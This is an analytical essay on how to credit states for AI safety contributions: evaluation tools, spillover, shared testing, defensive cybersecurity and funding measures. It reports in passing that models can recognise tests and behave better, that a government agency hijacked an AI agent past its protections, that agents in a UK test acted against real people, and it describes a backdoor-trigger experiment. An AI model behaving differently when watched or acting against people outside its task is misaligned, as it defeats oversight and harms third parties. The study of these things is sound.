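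There is good evidence that people use Inspect and Petri, but little evidence that the tools have made AI systems safer. A test lowers the risk only if a developer changes or withholds a model because of the result. Inspect's named users are mostly evaluators. Petri's most visible user among frontier developers is Anthropic, which made the tool and would probably have tested its models anyway. Neither organisation's announcement mentions a model that a developer retrained or withheld because of a test.

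### When everyone relies on the same tool

Wide uptake also creates a risk, because a shared tool can fail for all its users at once. Models can often detect from small artificial details that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added countermeasures and 70 new scenarios in January. Version 3 has an add-on that tests a model with the same instructions and surrounding software as in real use. If a future model still learned to recognise Petri's scenarios, everyone who relied on Petri would be falsely reassured.

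How much this matters depends on which models each evaluator tests. If three evaluators examine the same dangerous model, overlap between their tests is wasteful, as with the detection tools described earlier. If each test misses the danger 10% of the time, three independent tests all miss it only 0.1% of the time, but three evaluators who share one test still miss it 10% of the time.

But suppose that three developers each have a dangerous model and test only their own, using tests that each have a 10% chance of missing the danger. If the tests fail independently, the chance that at least one model goes undetected is about 27%. If the developers share a test that fails for all of them together, the chance is only 10%, but a failure means that all three models go undetected. A shared tool is therefore worst where states rely on each other's evaluators for a second opinion, or where harm grows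 sharply with the number of simultaneous failures.

Inspect is less exposed to this problem than Petri because evaluators can write different tests within it, but those tests still share its code. A partner could also hide a weakness in shared software it contributed to, a possibility Bucknall and colleagues raise for jointly built infrastructure. For verification tools, which carry a similar risk, they suggest developing the code in public and rewarding people who find flaws. A credit based only on the number of users would favour whichever tool was already the most popular, and so encourage everyone to rely on it.

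### Capability spillover

Safety research often also makes AI systems more powerful, which is called capability spillover. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", because many safety measures also require advanced capabilities to work. They count the shutdown mechanisms and incident protocols mentioned earlier as separable from capabilities, along with access controls, documentation standards and tools for detecting harmful content. They consider improvements in reliability and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do) to be entangled with capabilities.

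Testing frameworks appear on both of the paper's lists, with those that need sophisticated AI reasoning on the entangled side. The paper also uses interpretability as an example of entanglement, but later includes interpretability tools in the work that states could credibly separate from capabilities. Both classifications are reasonable, since interpretability research includes both tools that flag deceptive answers and theories of how models reason. An assessor therefore has to judge spillover for each project rather than for the field as a whole.

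Bucknall and colleagues look in more detail at four kinds of work that rival states might do together. They ask whether each could advance AI capabilities generally, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information or give a hostile partner an opening to cause harm. Relying on expert judgement rather than measurement, they conclude that rivals can more easily work together on verification research and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations.

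Verification here means checking claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a developer used for a training run. A method for proving that figure doesn't show anyone how to train a better model, and protocols mostly record what all parties already know. Some mathematical techniques for checking a system are exceptions, because they could reveal properties that even its developers didn't know about. General software for safety research could also speed up ordinary AI research, although so much such software already exists that a little more may not matter.

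Evaluations pose a problem when they try to find out the most a model can do, because techniques that help evaluators discover dangerous abilities can also help developers sell better products. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved performance on many tasks, and some reasoning models now come with that instruction built in.

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both sides gained from preventing accidents and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Much alignment research has more spillover, because the methods that make a model behave well often also help make it work.

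Whether help to a rival should count against a credit depends on the aggregation rule. If the most advanced developer sets the risk for everyone, a rival that catches up does not increase it, although the government that paid for the research will still regard the rival's progress as a loss. If hazards from different developers add up, the rival's more capable models increase the world's risk.

### When a better safety score only means a better model

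Ren and colleagues asked whether standard safety tests measure anything other than general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, using the pattern that best explained how the models differed across twelve ordinary benchmarks on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. That pattern accounted for 70.8% of the variation. They then calculated how closely a model's rank on each safety test followed its capability rank, and did the same for the computing used in training, where they could estimate it. They found much the same with a separate set of 27 base models, which have not had the extra training that makes a chatbot.

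The table gives some of the results. A higher score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models scored worse on safety.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model answers questions about long texts, a task in oversight research | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
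| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| CrowS-Pairs | It avoids stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | It resists tricks that people have written to get round its safeguards | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids seeking power and doing harm in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |
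| WMDP (biology) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. About half of the safety tests largely tracked capability, so a developer could improve its scores on them just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present such gains as progress on safety. They think companies do it for their public image and researchers to win grants. Credits for safety research would give governments a motive to do it too.

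The study shows that more capable models get better safety scores. It does not measure capability spillover, which would mean testing whether safety research makes models more capable. A rise in a safety score is therefore poor evidence of a contribution to safety unless somebody has ruled out the possibility that the model simply became more capable. Researchers can do that by holding the model fixed and changing only the safety method, or by choosing a measure less correlated with capability. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models because it combines calibration and accuracy. A measure of calibration error alone has a correlation of only 20.1%.

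The models in the study, such as Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, are far behind those of late 2026, so the exact figures are out of date. Ren and colleagues noticed that two older tests, which may once have measured something distinct, had come to track capability. Petri, a more recent tool, tests behaviour rather than knowledge, which helps because the behavioural tests of ethics were the ones in the 2024 results whose scores did not simply rise with capability. But if more capable models are better at noticing tests, their Petri scores could rise with capability without any change in how they behave outside the test.

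*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on a small language model deliberately given a hidden trigger that made it misbehave. The experimenters found an adjustment to the model's internal activity that almost completely suppressed the misbehaviour. They then translated the adjustment for two larger models with the same flaw, and the trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to under 5%. A rise in general capability can't explain the drop, because the models were the same before and after.

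### Net value can be negative

The net value of a safety contribution is the risk it removes minus the risk it adds through spillover. Suppose a developer with hazard h adopts a method that removes a share e of that hazard but also makes the developer's models more capable, which raises the remaining hazard by a share s. The resulting hazard is h(1 − e)(1 + s), which is higher than before if s is greater than e/(1 − e). A method that removes half the hazard would have to double the rest to cancel its benefit, but one that removes 20% would only have to raise the rest by 25%.

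The bigger danger is that some developers adopt the part of a method that improves capability but not the part that improves safety. In the earlier example, P, Q and R have hazards of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05. If e is 50% and s is 40%, adopting the whole method cuts P's and Q's hazards by 30% each, and their combined hazard falls from 0.05 to 0.035. R uses the part that improves performance and ignores the safety part, which costs money, so its hazard rises from 0.05 to 0.07. Total hazard therefore rises from 0.10 to 0.105.

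The state that paid for this research should receive zero credit at most, although an assessor who looked only at P and Q would give it generous credit. The spillover matters less if other researchers would soon have found the same improvement, because then it only makes the added danger arrive sooner. It matters more if developers respond to safer models by moving faster.

A state can sometimes avoid the problem by publishing only part of its research. Blomquist and colleagues suggest using trusted intermediaries, or sharing the main methods while protecting the sensitive details. Either approach would reduce the harm from R but might keep a useful method from careful developers whom nobody thought to include.

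States could also fund research with a better ratio of safety to spillover. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's services to study open-weight models. One hypothesis the company proposes for researchers to test is that training can improve the skills defenders need, such as detecting attacks, while adding little to the skills attackers need.

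### Does good safety research need frontier development?

A leading state might argue that its frontier development offsets some of the risk it creates, because the best safety research needs the best models. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this argument but rejects its conclusion. Researchers who study weaker systems often can't tell whether their results will hold for stronger ones. Capable models can also do alignment research, and OpenAI once planned to build an automated researcher to do it. If both points are right, slowing AI development would also slow safety research.

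Part of their reply is that racing leaves less time for research at every stage. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have each generation of models for half as long before the next one replaces it. In symbols, let c be the level of capability, r(c) the safety progress that researchers make per month with models at that level, and v(c) the number of levels that developers advance per month. The progress that researchers have made by the time models reach level C is

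∫₀^C r(c)/v(c) dc

Doubling v halves this total, however steeply r rises with capability. Rushing towards better models can therefore be a mistake even if they greatly improve safety research. The argument assumes that r at each capability level stays the same when development speeds up. A race that brought in enough extra safety funding could change that, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition to pull both people and AI systems into capability work instead.

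They also point out that much safety research tries to find out whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use to a developer that is not in a position to stop. Some of the risks they list, such as a preventive war over AI or the misuse of a perfectly obedient system, would remain even if researchers solved alignment. Those risks call for laws and agreements, which faster models do little to speed up.

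Their reply is weaker if a rival will advance the frontier regardless. A state that slows down alone may gain little extra time at each level, and its researchers may lose access to the newest systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't claim to know whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will. They doubt that any state could be certain, since its own choices affect what the rival does.

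Researchers may also not need the largest models. Upadhyay and colleagues want frontier developers to release a small "analog" of each major model, trained on the same data and at most 5% of its size. They estimate that a version with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, roughly 0.1% of the frontier model's training budget. Their case depends on safety methods carrying over from small models to large ones, as the adjustment for the hidden trigger did. But that experiment only tested transfer from half a billion parameters to 3 billion, and another that they describe went up to 8 billion. Frontier models are far larger, and some of their most worrying behaviour, such as acting differently when they detect signs of a test, may hardly appear in small ones.

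Open-weight models also let a country with no frontier developer of its own do safety research on fairly recent capabilities, at least in cybersecurity, though it relies on others to build the models. The UK AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed frontier models from 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

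Researchers need access to a capable model, and the leading state can grant this without training a more dangerous one. It could earn credit for letting outside researchers examine its developers' existing models in depth, or for getting those developers to release small analogs of them. The training run is a poor candidate for credit because the developers would have carried it out for commercial reasons anyway.

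## Shared evaluations and defensive technologies

As with Inspect and Petri, a test that detects danger in a frontier model lowers the risk only if somebody acts on the result.

Let D be the chance that a model causes a catastrophe if its developer releases it as it is. Let d be the chance that a test reveals the danger, and a the chance that this discovery stops the harm, perhaps because the developer repairs the model or a government blocks it. The remaining danger is

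D × (1 − d × a)

If D is 10%, d is 70% and a is 50%, the remaining danger is 6.5%. Of this, the test missed 3 percentage points and found 3.5 that nobody stopped.

| Situation | Detection (d) | Action (a) | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 70% | 50% | 6.5% |
| Better test | 90% | 50% | 5.5% |
| Stronger response | 70% | 70% | 5.1% |
| Perfect test, same response | 100% | 50% | 5% |
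| Same test, response always works | 70% | 100% | 3% |
| Perfect test, no response | 100% | 0% | 10% |

An extra point of detection is worth D × a, and an extra point of action is worth D × d, so improving whichever is lower adds more value. But a state that writes a test usually controls only detection, while the developer and its home government control the response. The same test from a country with no frontier developers might be worth nothing one year and a great deal the next if another country passes a law that lets its government block dangerous models.

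A test can even make things worse. Suppose a developer without a test would release the model slowly and watch it closely, and this would prevent the harm 40% of the time, leaving a 6% risk of catastrophe. If the developer drops these precautions because it has a test, the risk is 6.5%. Even a clean result justifies only limited confidence. If the test never raises a false alarm, a model that passes still has a 3.2% chance of causing the catastrophe.

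### What testers gain and lose by sharing

*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) points out that many states have no means of testing AI for safety. It proposes a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared categories of risk and rules on what developers must disclose. States that can't run their own tests could use other countries' results to decide which systems to allow. Those with testers also benefit, because common methods let them compare results and spot each other's mistakes.

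Incident reports may take the least effort to share. On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. Its testers had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with AI agents that had open internet access and fewer safety filters than usual. In 10 of those runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and the institute published its account a week later. OpenAI, which had models in the test, promised to work with national institutes and other developers on safer ways to run such evaluations. Other testers can now easily check their own systems for the same weakness. But the formula leaves out harm caused by testing, such as this incident, and an assessor should subtract that harm from the benefit.

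Sharing the tests themselves is riskier. Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores. Canada's AI Safety Institute discusses this contamination in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post for the country's industry department, ISED. Publishers can add marker text that helps reveal it, but the institute thinks that only withholding a large part of the questions would reduce it substantially. Some tests are also hazardous to read because their questions and answers explain how to make a weapon or attack a network. Bucknall and colleagues raise a further problem for sharing between rivals, which is that tests for weapons-related abilities draw on secret national security information.

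*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) suggests that the British and American institutes share some categories of information with their foreign counterparts, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. The Canadian institute would vary the detail by audience. The public would get the purpose, method and limits of a test, while developers and trusted governments could also get the techniques that broke a model's safeguards. A credit scheme that counted only public releases would reward the wrong behaviour, because a state that privately tells a developer how to break its model's safeguards has probably done more good than one that publishes the method.

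People can also read too much into shared results. In the Canadian institute's example, a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 tasks could plausibly score from 74% to 89% on similar tasks, so a rival that succeeds on 87 may be no better. If every new model scores close to the maximum, the test is no longer much use for comparing them.

Tests also become less useful over time as questions leak, models gain abilities the tests don't cover, and models get better at recognizing tests. If each new generation of models reduces a test's chance of detecting danger by a fifth, the remaining danger in the example rises from 6.5% to 7.2% after one generation and 7.8% after two. Credit for a test should therefore expire unless the state keeps updating the test.

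### What governments have tested together

The main forum for joint testing is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its current name in December 2025, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China is not a member. The members met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice, which covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and getting a model to show its full abilities, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

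Members have announced three joint tests. In the first, in November 2024, they tested one model on two software platforms, and the lessons Singapore AISI reports are about method rather than the model. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry.

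The same nine members ran the third test in July 2025, on AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of just answering questions. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives the results. One part of the test covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. Even in their best languages, the two models behaved safely in only about 57% and 35% of cases, whereas the highest rates in an earlier test of conversation were around 99%. The testers also tried using AI models as judges, but these disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases and were too lenient in most languages.

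In the cybersecurity tests, the two models ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the testers may have underestimated what the models could do. Errors like these make testers less likely to detect a danger, so finding them early is useful.

There is no public sign that any of the three exercises changed a release, and the members did not design them to. They kept the names of the models in the third exercise secret and said they were mainly interested in method. The exercises could improve later tests, which would deserve some credit once somebody acts on one of those tests. States with no frontier developer made notable contributions. Kenya, for example, supplied tasks and tools and helped check results, and a leading state might not have thought to test in Kiswahili.

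Governments have had more direct influence when they tested a product with its developer's help. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combined ordinary software flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and got past the protections of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CyberScoop reports that the British institute also helped test and improve safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and that OpenAI gave it unreleased safeguard prototypes and versions of the models without guardrails for this work.

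These results led to repairs, but neither account mentions a developer that cancelled or postponed a release because of them. Developers are probably much more likely to act when they lose little by doing so. A developer will fix a software flaw quickly, but it loses revenue, and perhaps its lead, if it holds back a model.

Testers also need permission to examine models. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute, something it had never done before (Jones, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, 2026). Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). By 11 October it had reportedly dropped the request (The Straits Times,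 *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). While such a ban lasts, the excluded institute cannot detect dangers before release, however good its tests are. An agreement could credit a state for giving foreign testers access to its developers' models, but only for as long as that access lasts.

### Defences that don't need the developer's help

Evaluations and alignment tools reduce risk only if the people who control a dangerous model use them. Defensive technologies protect potential victims without the attacker's cooperation. For example, a hospital that has fixed the flaws in its software is safer from a criminal with a stolen model, a hostile government's hackers and an AI system that has escaped its developer.

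In the earlier example, developer R accounted for half the hazard and refused to use the safety method, so the method did nothing about that half. With a defence, R's refusal doesn't matter. Let Lₖ be the loss that possible victim k can expect, e the share of that loss that the defence prevents, and vₖ the extent, from 0 to 1, to which k installs it. The total expected loss falls by

e × (v₁L₁ + v₂L₂ + … + vₙLₙ)

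This formula doesn't include developers. Uptake depends instead on the potential victims, who at least want to be safe but may lack the money or skill to adopt defences. Defences also can't protect people from every risk, such as a war that starts because one government fears another's AI.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 that societies should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. He called this differential technological development. The reasoning is that the order of invention matters even if people eventually invent everything that is possible. A vaccine, for example, is much more useful before a pandemic than after it. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in 2022 and distinguished three kinds of technology worth advancing early. Safety technologies, such as alignment tools,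 make a dangerous technology itself less harmful. Defensive technologies, such as software patches, protect people from it, and substitutes provide the same benefit in a less dangerous way.

Suppose a new kind of attack carries a 4% chance of catastrophe for each year that it is possible and no defence is in place. If the defence arrives two years after the attack becomes possible, the total risk is about 8%. Either bringing the defence forward or delaying the attack by six months reduces this to about 6%. If a state's research brings the defence forward by six months but its frontier development also brings the attack forward by six months, the risk remains about 8%.

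In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for a related programme called "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. He wants faster progress on technologies that favour defence, such as resilient infrastructure, protection against disease, secure software and ways to check information. Buterin puts less weight than Bostrom on slowing technologies down and more on decentralisation. He prefers defences that anyone can use to those that need a central authority to decide who deserves protection.

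### When defence gains more than attack

Many tools help both attackers and defenders. For example, an AI model that finds software flaws can help a defender fix them or an attacker exploit them. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that when both sides invest more, attackers may benefit at first and defenders later.

A simple model shows how this can happen with software. Suppose a program has N flaws, attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability x, and what one side finds is independent of what the other finds. Defenders fix a share f of the flaws they find before attackers can use them. The number of flaws that attackers can use is then

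N × x × (1 − f × x)

For a program with 1,000 flaws, this gives:

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | If they fix half | If they fix 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 95 | 99 |
| 50% | 250 | 375 | 470 |
| 90% | 90 | 495 | 803 |

If defenders fix everything they find, better search helps attackers until x reaches 50% and helps defenders above that. If they fix half or less of what they find, better search helps attackers at every value of x. So a state that shares a better tool for finding flaws may make the world less safe unless people can also fix what it finds.

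Defenders can do better if they get the tool first. If they find 90% of the flaws while attackers still find 10%, and they fix every flaw they find, only 10 flaws remain usable. But if they fix only 12% of the flaws they find, 89 remain usable, hardly better than the 99 before anyone had the tool. At that same rate of fixing, the number of usable flaws rises to 803 when the attackers catch up.

In the model, the number of flaws is fixed, but companies keep adding new ones. In November 2026, the security company Alt Security reported dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Many of the flaws it had disclosed privately were still unfixed, according to Matthews (2026) in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*.

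### Project Glasswing

The largest attempt to give defenders a head start is Project Glasswing. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, rather than releasing it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within weeks, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the apparently serious flaws from those scans and confirmed about 91% as real.

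Fixing these flaws has gone much more slowly. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The company said that many reports were recent and that it had probably missed some patches, but it also described maintainers as overloaded, and some had asked it to slow down. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches, about 12%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes against 37,966 findings. VulnCheck sells its own security products, and many of those findings had not yet reached a maintainer. But it also notes that curl, a widely used data-transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

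An assessor could therefore put the size of this contribution at 37,966, 5,087, 629 or 217. Only the last two figures count anything that makes a user safer, and only once the user installs the update.

The 12% only approximates the model's f, since more patches will come and attackers may never find some of the flaws. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. If that is right, attackers may soon get similar tools while most of the reported flaws in open-source software are still unpatched.

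The head start also meant less openness. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected that hardly any of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic wanted people to trust its figures without details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). The company had a good reason for some of this secrecy, because publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would show attackers where to look. A state that claimed credit for such a programme would face the same difficulty, and might have to let a trusted assessor inspect the evidence in private.

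Glasswing counts as differential development in Bostrom's sense if the alternative was releasing the model to everyone, because restricting access put defenders ahead of attackers. The case is weaker if the alternative was not building the model, because the model advances an ability that attackers want, and building it may have encouraged other developers to follow. A state should get credit, at most, for the restriction and the patches, not for the model itself.

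### Proofs in place of patches

Patching most of a program's flaws may still leave it exposed, because an attacker may need only one. If a program has 10 flaws and an attacker has an independent 20% chance of finding each, the chance of a break-in is 89%. Fixing five of the flaws lowers it only to 67%, and fixing nine still leaves 20%. Most of the benefit comes from the last few fixes, but ordinary testing can't show that no flaws remain.

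Formal verification can rule out the kinds of flaw it covers, because a proof applies to every input within stated limits. Until recently it was far too expensive for most software. For example, the proof for one small operating system kernel, seL4, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

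Users don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. A small program called a proof checker checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes it nearly impossible to get a false proof accepted. This is valuable between rivals because a Chinese engineer can run the checker on a proof published by an American company without needing anyone's assurances. Few other contributions to safety are so easy for a suspicious government to verify.

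However, the checker doesn't establish whether the proof covers what matters. The October proofs concern 239 test programs that feed inputs to the libraries. They show that these programs finish without crashing or misusing memory on inputs under 64 megabytes, in a model of a Linux system with a RISC-V processor, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Most phones and servers use other processors, so they run different compiled code from the code in the proofs. A library that never crashes can still reveal a password. Users on any processor do benefit from fixes to the bugs Claude found in the shared source code, once they update.

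### Who is protected

Glasswing's results differ greatly between organisations that have engineers and those that don't. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of a related Anthropic product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, faster than the open-source projects did. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source projects mostly rely on volunteers. Installing the patches falls to people with even less time. A hospital or a water company with no security staff may run old software for years, and a published patch can put it at greater risk by showing attackers where the flaw is.

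Paying to fix flaws can therefore do more good than paying for another tool to find them. OpenAI's Patch the Planet gives open-source maintainers AI tools and covers part of the cost of using them. Security researchers check the reports and remove duplicates before the maintainers see them. CyberMaterial reports that the programme produced 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects in its first week. A state could fund similar work abroad, including helping hospitals update their software.

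Other people lack a defence because its owner refuses them access. Economists call something a club good if many people can use it at once but the supplier can exclude some, as with the satellite networks mentioned earlier. Access to Mythos Preview was a club good. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the best tools. In October, it merged Glasswing with another programme into three levels of access (Todd, 2026, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). By July, the Trump administration was also dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). Buterin's programme was meant to avoid this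 kind of central control.

Suppose ten countries each face 10 units of risk from AI-run cyberattacks, 100 in all, and one of them develops a defence that halves the risk wherever people install it.

| Who installs the defence | Fall in total risk | Fall in risk to the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| All ten countries | 50 | 45 |
| The supplier and the four others with enough skilled staff | 25 | 20 |
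| The supplier and three allies | 20 | 15 |
| The same four, and a quarter of the prevented harm shifts to the other six | 15 | 10 |
| The supplier alone | 5 | 0 |

A defence that the supplier shares only with allies does a third as much for other countries as one that everybody installs, even though it cost the same to develop. If attackers then turn to easier targets, the six countries that aren't allies end up worse off than before. If an agreement gave the supplier full credit, those six would have to recognise a contribution that had harmed them. The second row shows that free access isn't enough, since a defence that half the world can't install does little more for other countries than one shared only with allies.

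Parts of the same programme can deserve different credit. Anthropic's scan found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. Anyone in any country can now install a patch for it, including people whose governments would never get access to the model that found the flaw. A flaw that a Glasswing partner fixes in its own private network protects the partner and its customers. If a government paid for both fixes, every party to an agreement would credit it for the wolfSSL patch, while credit for the private fix would come mainly from the countries where the partner's customers live.

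## Measuring the size of a contribution

The parties to an agreement might all accept that the wolfSSL patch deserves credit but disagree about how much. One government might measure inputs, such as what the search for the flaw cost. Another might measure outputs, such as the number of devices that run the library, and a third might measure outcomes, such as the attacks that will now fail. Inputs are fairly easy to observe but are weak evidence of how much the patch reduced risk. The agreement is meant to improve outcomes, but nobody can observe them.

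| Measure | What an assessor sees | Who can check it | How a state can inflate it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Budgets and grants | National auditors | Relabel old spending, announce a sum twice | Whether the work succeeded |
| Researcher-years | Payrolls and job titles | Employers and funders | Rename capability researchers | Whether the work succeeded |
| Compute | Chips and running time | Cloud providers, up to a point | Label ordinary training as safety work | What the work found |
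| Papers | Publications | Anyone | Split one result into several papers | Whether developers use it |
| Tools and tests | Downloads, users, results | Anyone, if the records are public | Automate downloads, run many trivial tests | Whether anybody acts on the results |
| Risk reduction | Expert estimates and models | Nobody directly | Overstate the danger before, understate it after | Whether the estimate is right |

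### Money, people and compute

The measured size of a state's contribution depends on which spending is labelled as reducing AI risk, as Britain's budget package of October 2026 shows. The government set out around £600 million, most of it for defence against health and security threats from AI, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). The package includes £100 million for a new laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for work on countermeasures against pathogens. OpenAI and Anthropic will offer up to £200 million in credits for using their models in this biosecurity work. The package also includes £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £60 million more for the Sovereign AI Fund, which supports the domestic AI industry, as Ingham (2026) reports in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab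 in Budget*.

An assessor who counts only the institute gets £120 million. Adding biosecurity brings the total to £285 million, the companies' credits bring it to £485 million, and the industrial fund brings it to £545 million. Britain would presumably argue for one of the larger figures and a rival for the smallest. The companies' credits are the most awkward item, because they aren't public money and the companies set the price of their own models.

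Comparing countries is harder still. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the operating budget of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, at $15 million and estimates that it needs at least $84 million a year for its assigned tasks. The £120 million for the British institute, or about $161 million according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, is nearly eleven times CAISI's budget, but it adds to the institute's existing funding and may cover more than one year. The United States also pays for safety research through its science and defence agencies. In 2024, Canada announced C$50 million for its institute over five years. Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*, an early comparison of the institutes, left out five members, including Canada and South Korea, because they had not announced enough detail.

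Announced money may also never arrive. In June 2026, a US House committee advanced a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Congress appropriates money separately, so an authorised sum is only permission to spend. As with the Alignment Project's second round, an assessor should credit the money only after it has been spent.

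Counting researcher-years avoids some of these problems. If a safety researcher costs $500,000 a year in California and $100,000 elsewhere, $10 million pays for 20 researcher-years in California and 100 elsewhere. A credit for money spent would treat the two programmes as equal, while a credit for researcher-years would give the second five times as much. That is too much if the Californian researchers cost more because they are better.

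Even AI companies lack good records of how much compute they use for safety. Anthropic has estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety, but Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the estimate relies on best-effort labels for a single week of 2026. Cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but they have much more difficulty distinguishing safety research from capability research. Pledges are also weak evidence. In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years, but it dissolved the team responsible within a year. Percentages can mislead too, because a developer whose compute doubles every six months can keep safety's share constant and still quadruple its safety compute in a year, without giving safety any higher priority.

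### What NATO's spending targets teach

Governments have tested input accounting most thoroughly in defence. NATO has had a common definition of defence spending since the early 1950s, and in 2014 its members agreed to aim for 2% of GDP within a decade. At the June 2025 summit in The Hague, they set a new target of 5% by 2035. At least 3.5% is for core defence under the common definition, and up to 1.5% may go to related purposes such as protecting infrastructure and computer networks, preparing civilians for emergencies, and supporting innovation and the arms industry.

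Even NATO's core definition of defence spending leaves governments some choice. It includes the pensions of retired soldiers, which add nothing to a country's current military strength. In 2015, Britain stayed above 2% of GDP partly by counting items, such as war pensions, that NATO's rules allowed but Britain had previously left out.

The 1.5% category is far looser. Italian politicians suggested in 2025 that a planned €13.5 billion bridge to Sicily had military uses and could count toward it. The American ambassador to NATO, Matthew Whitaker, then warned allies against including bridges with no strategic military value. But armies need bridges, and no definition can determine exactly how military a particular bridge is.

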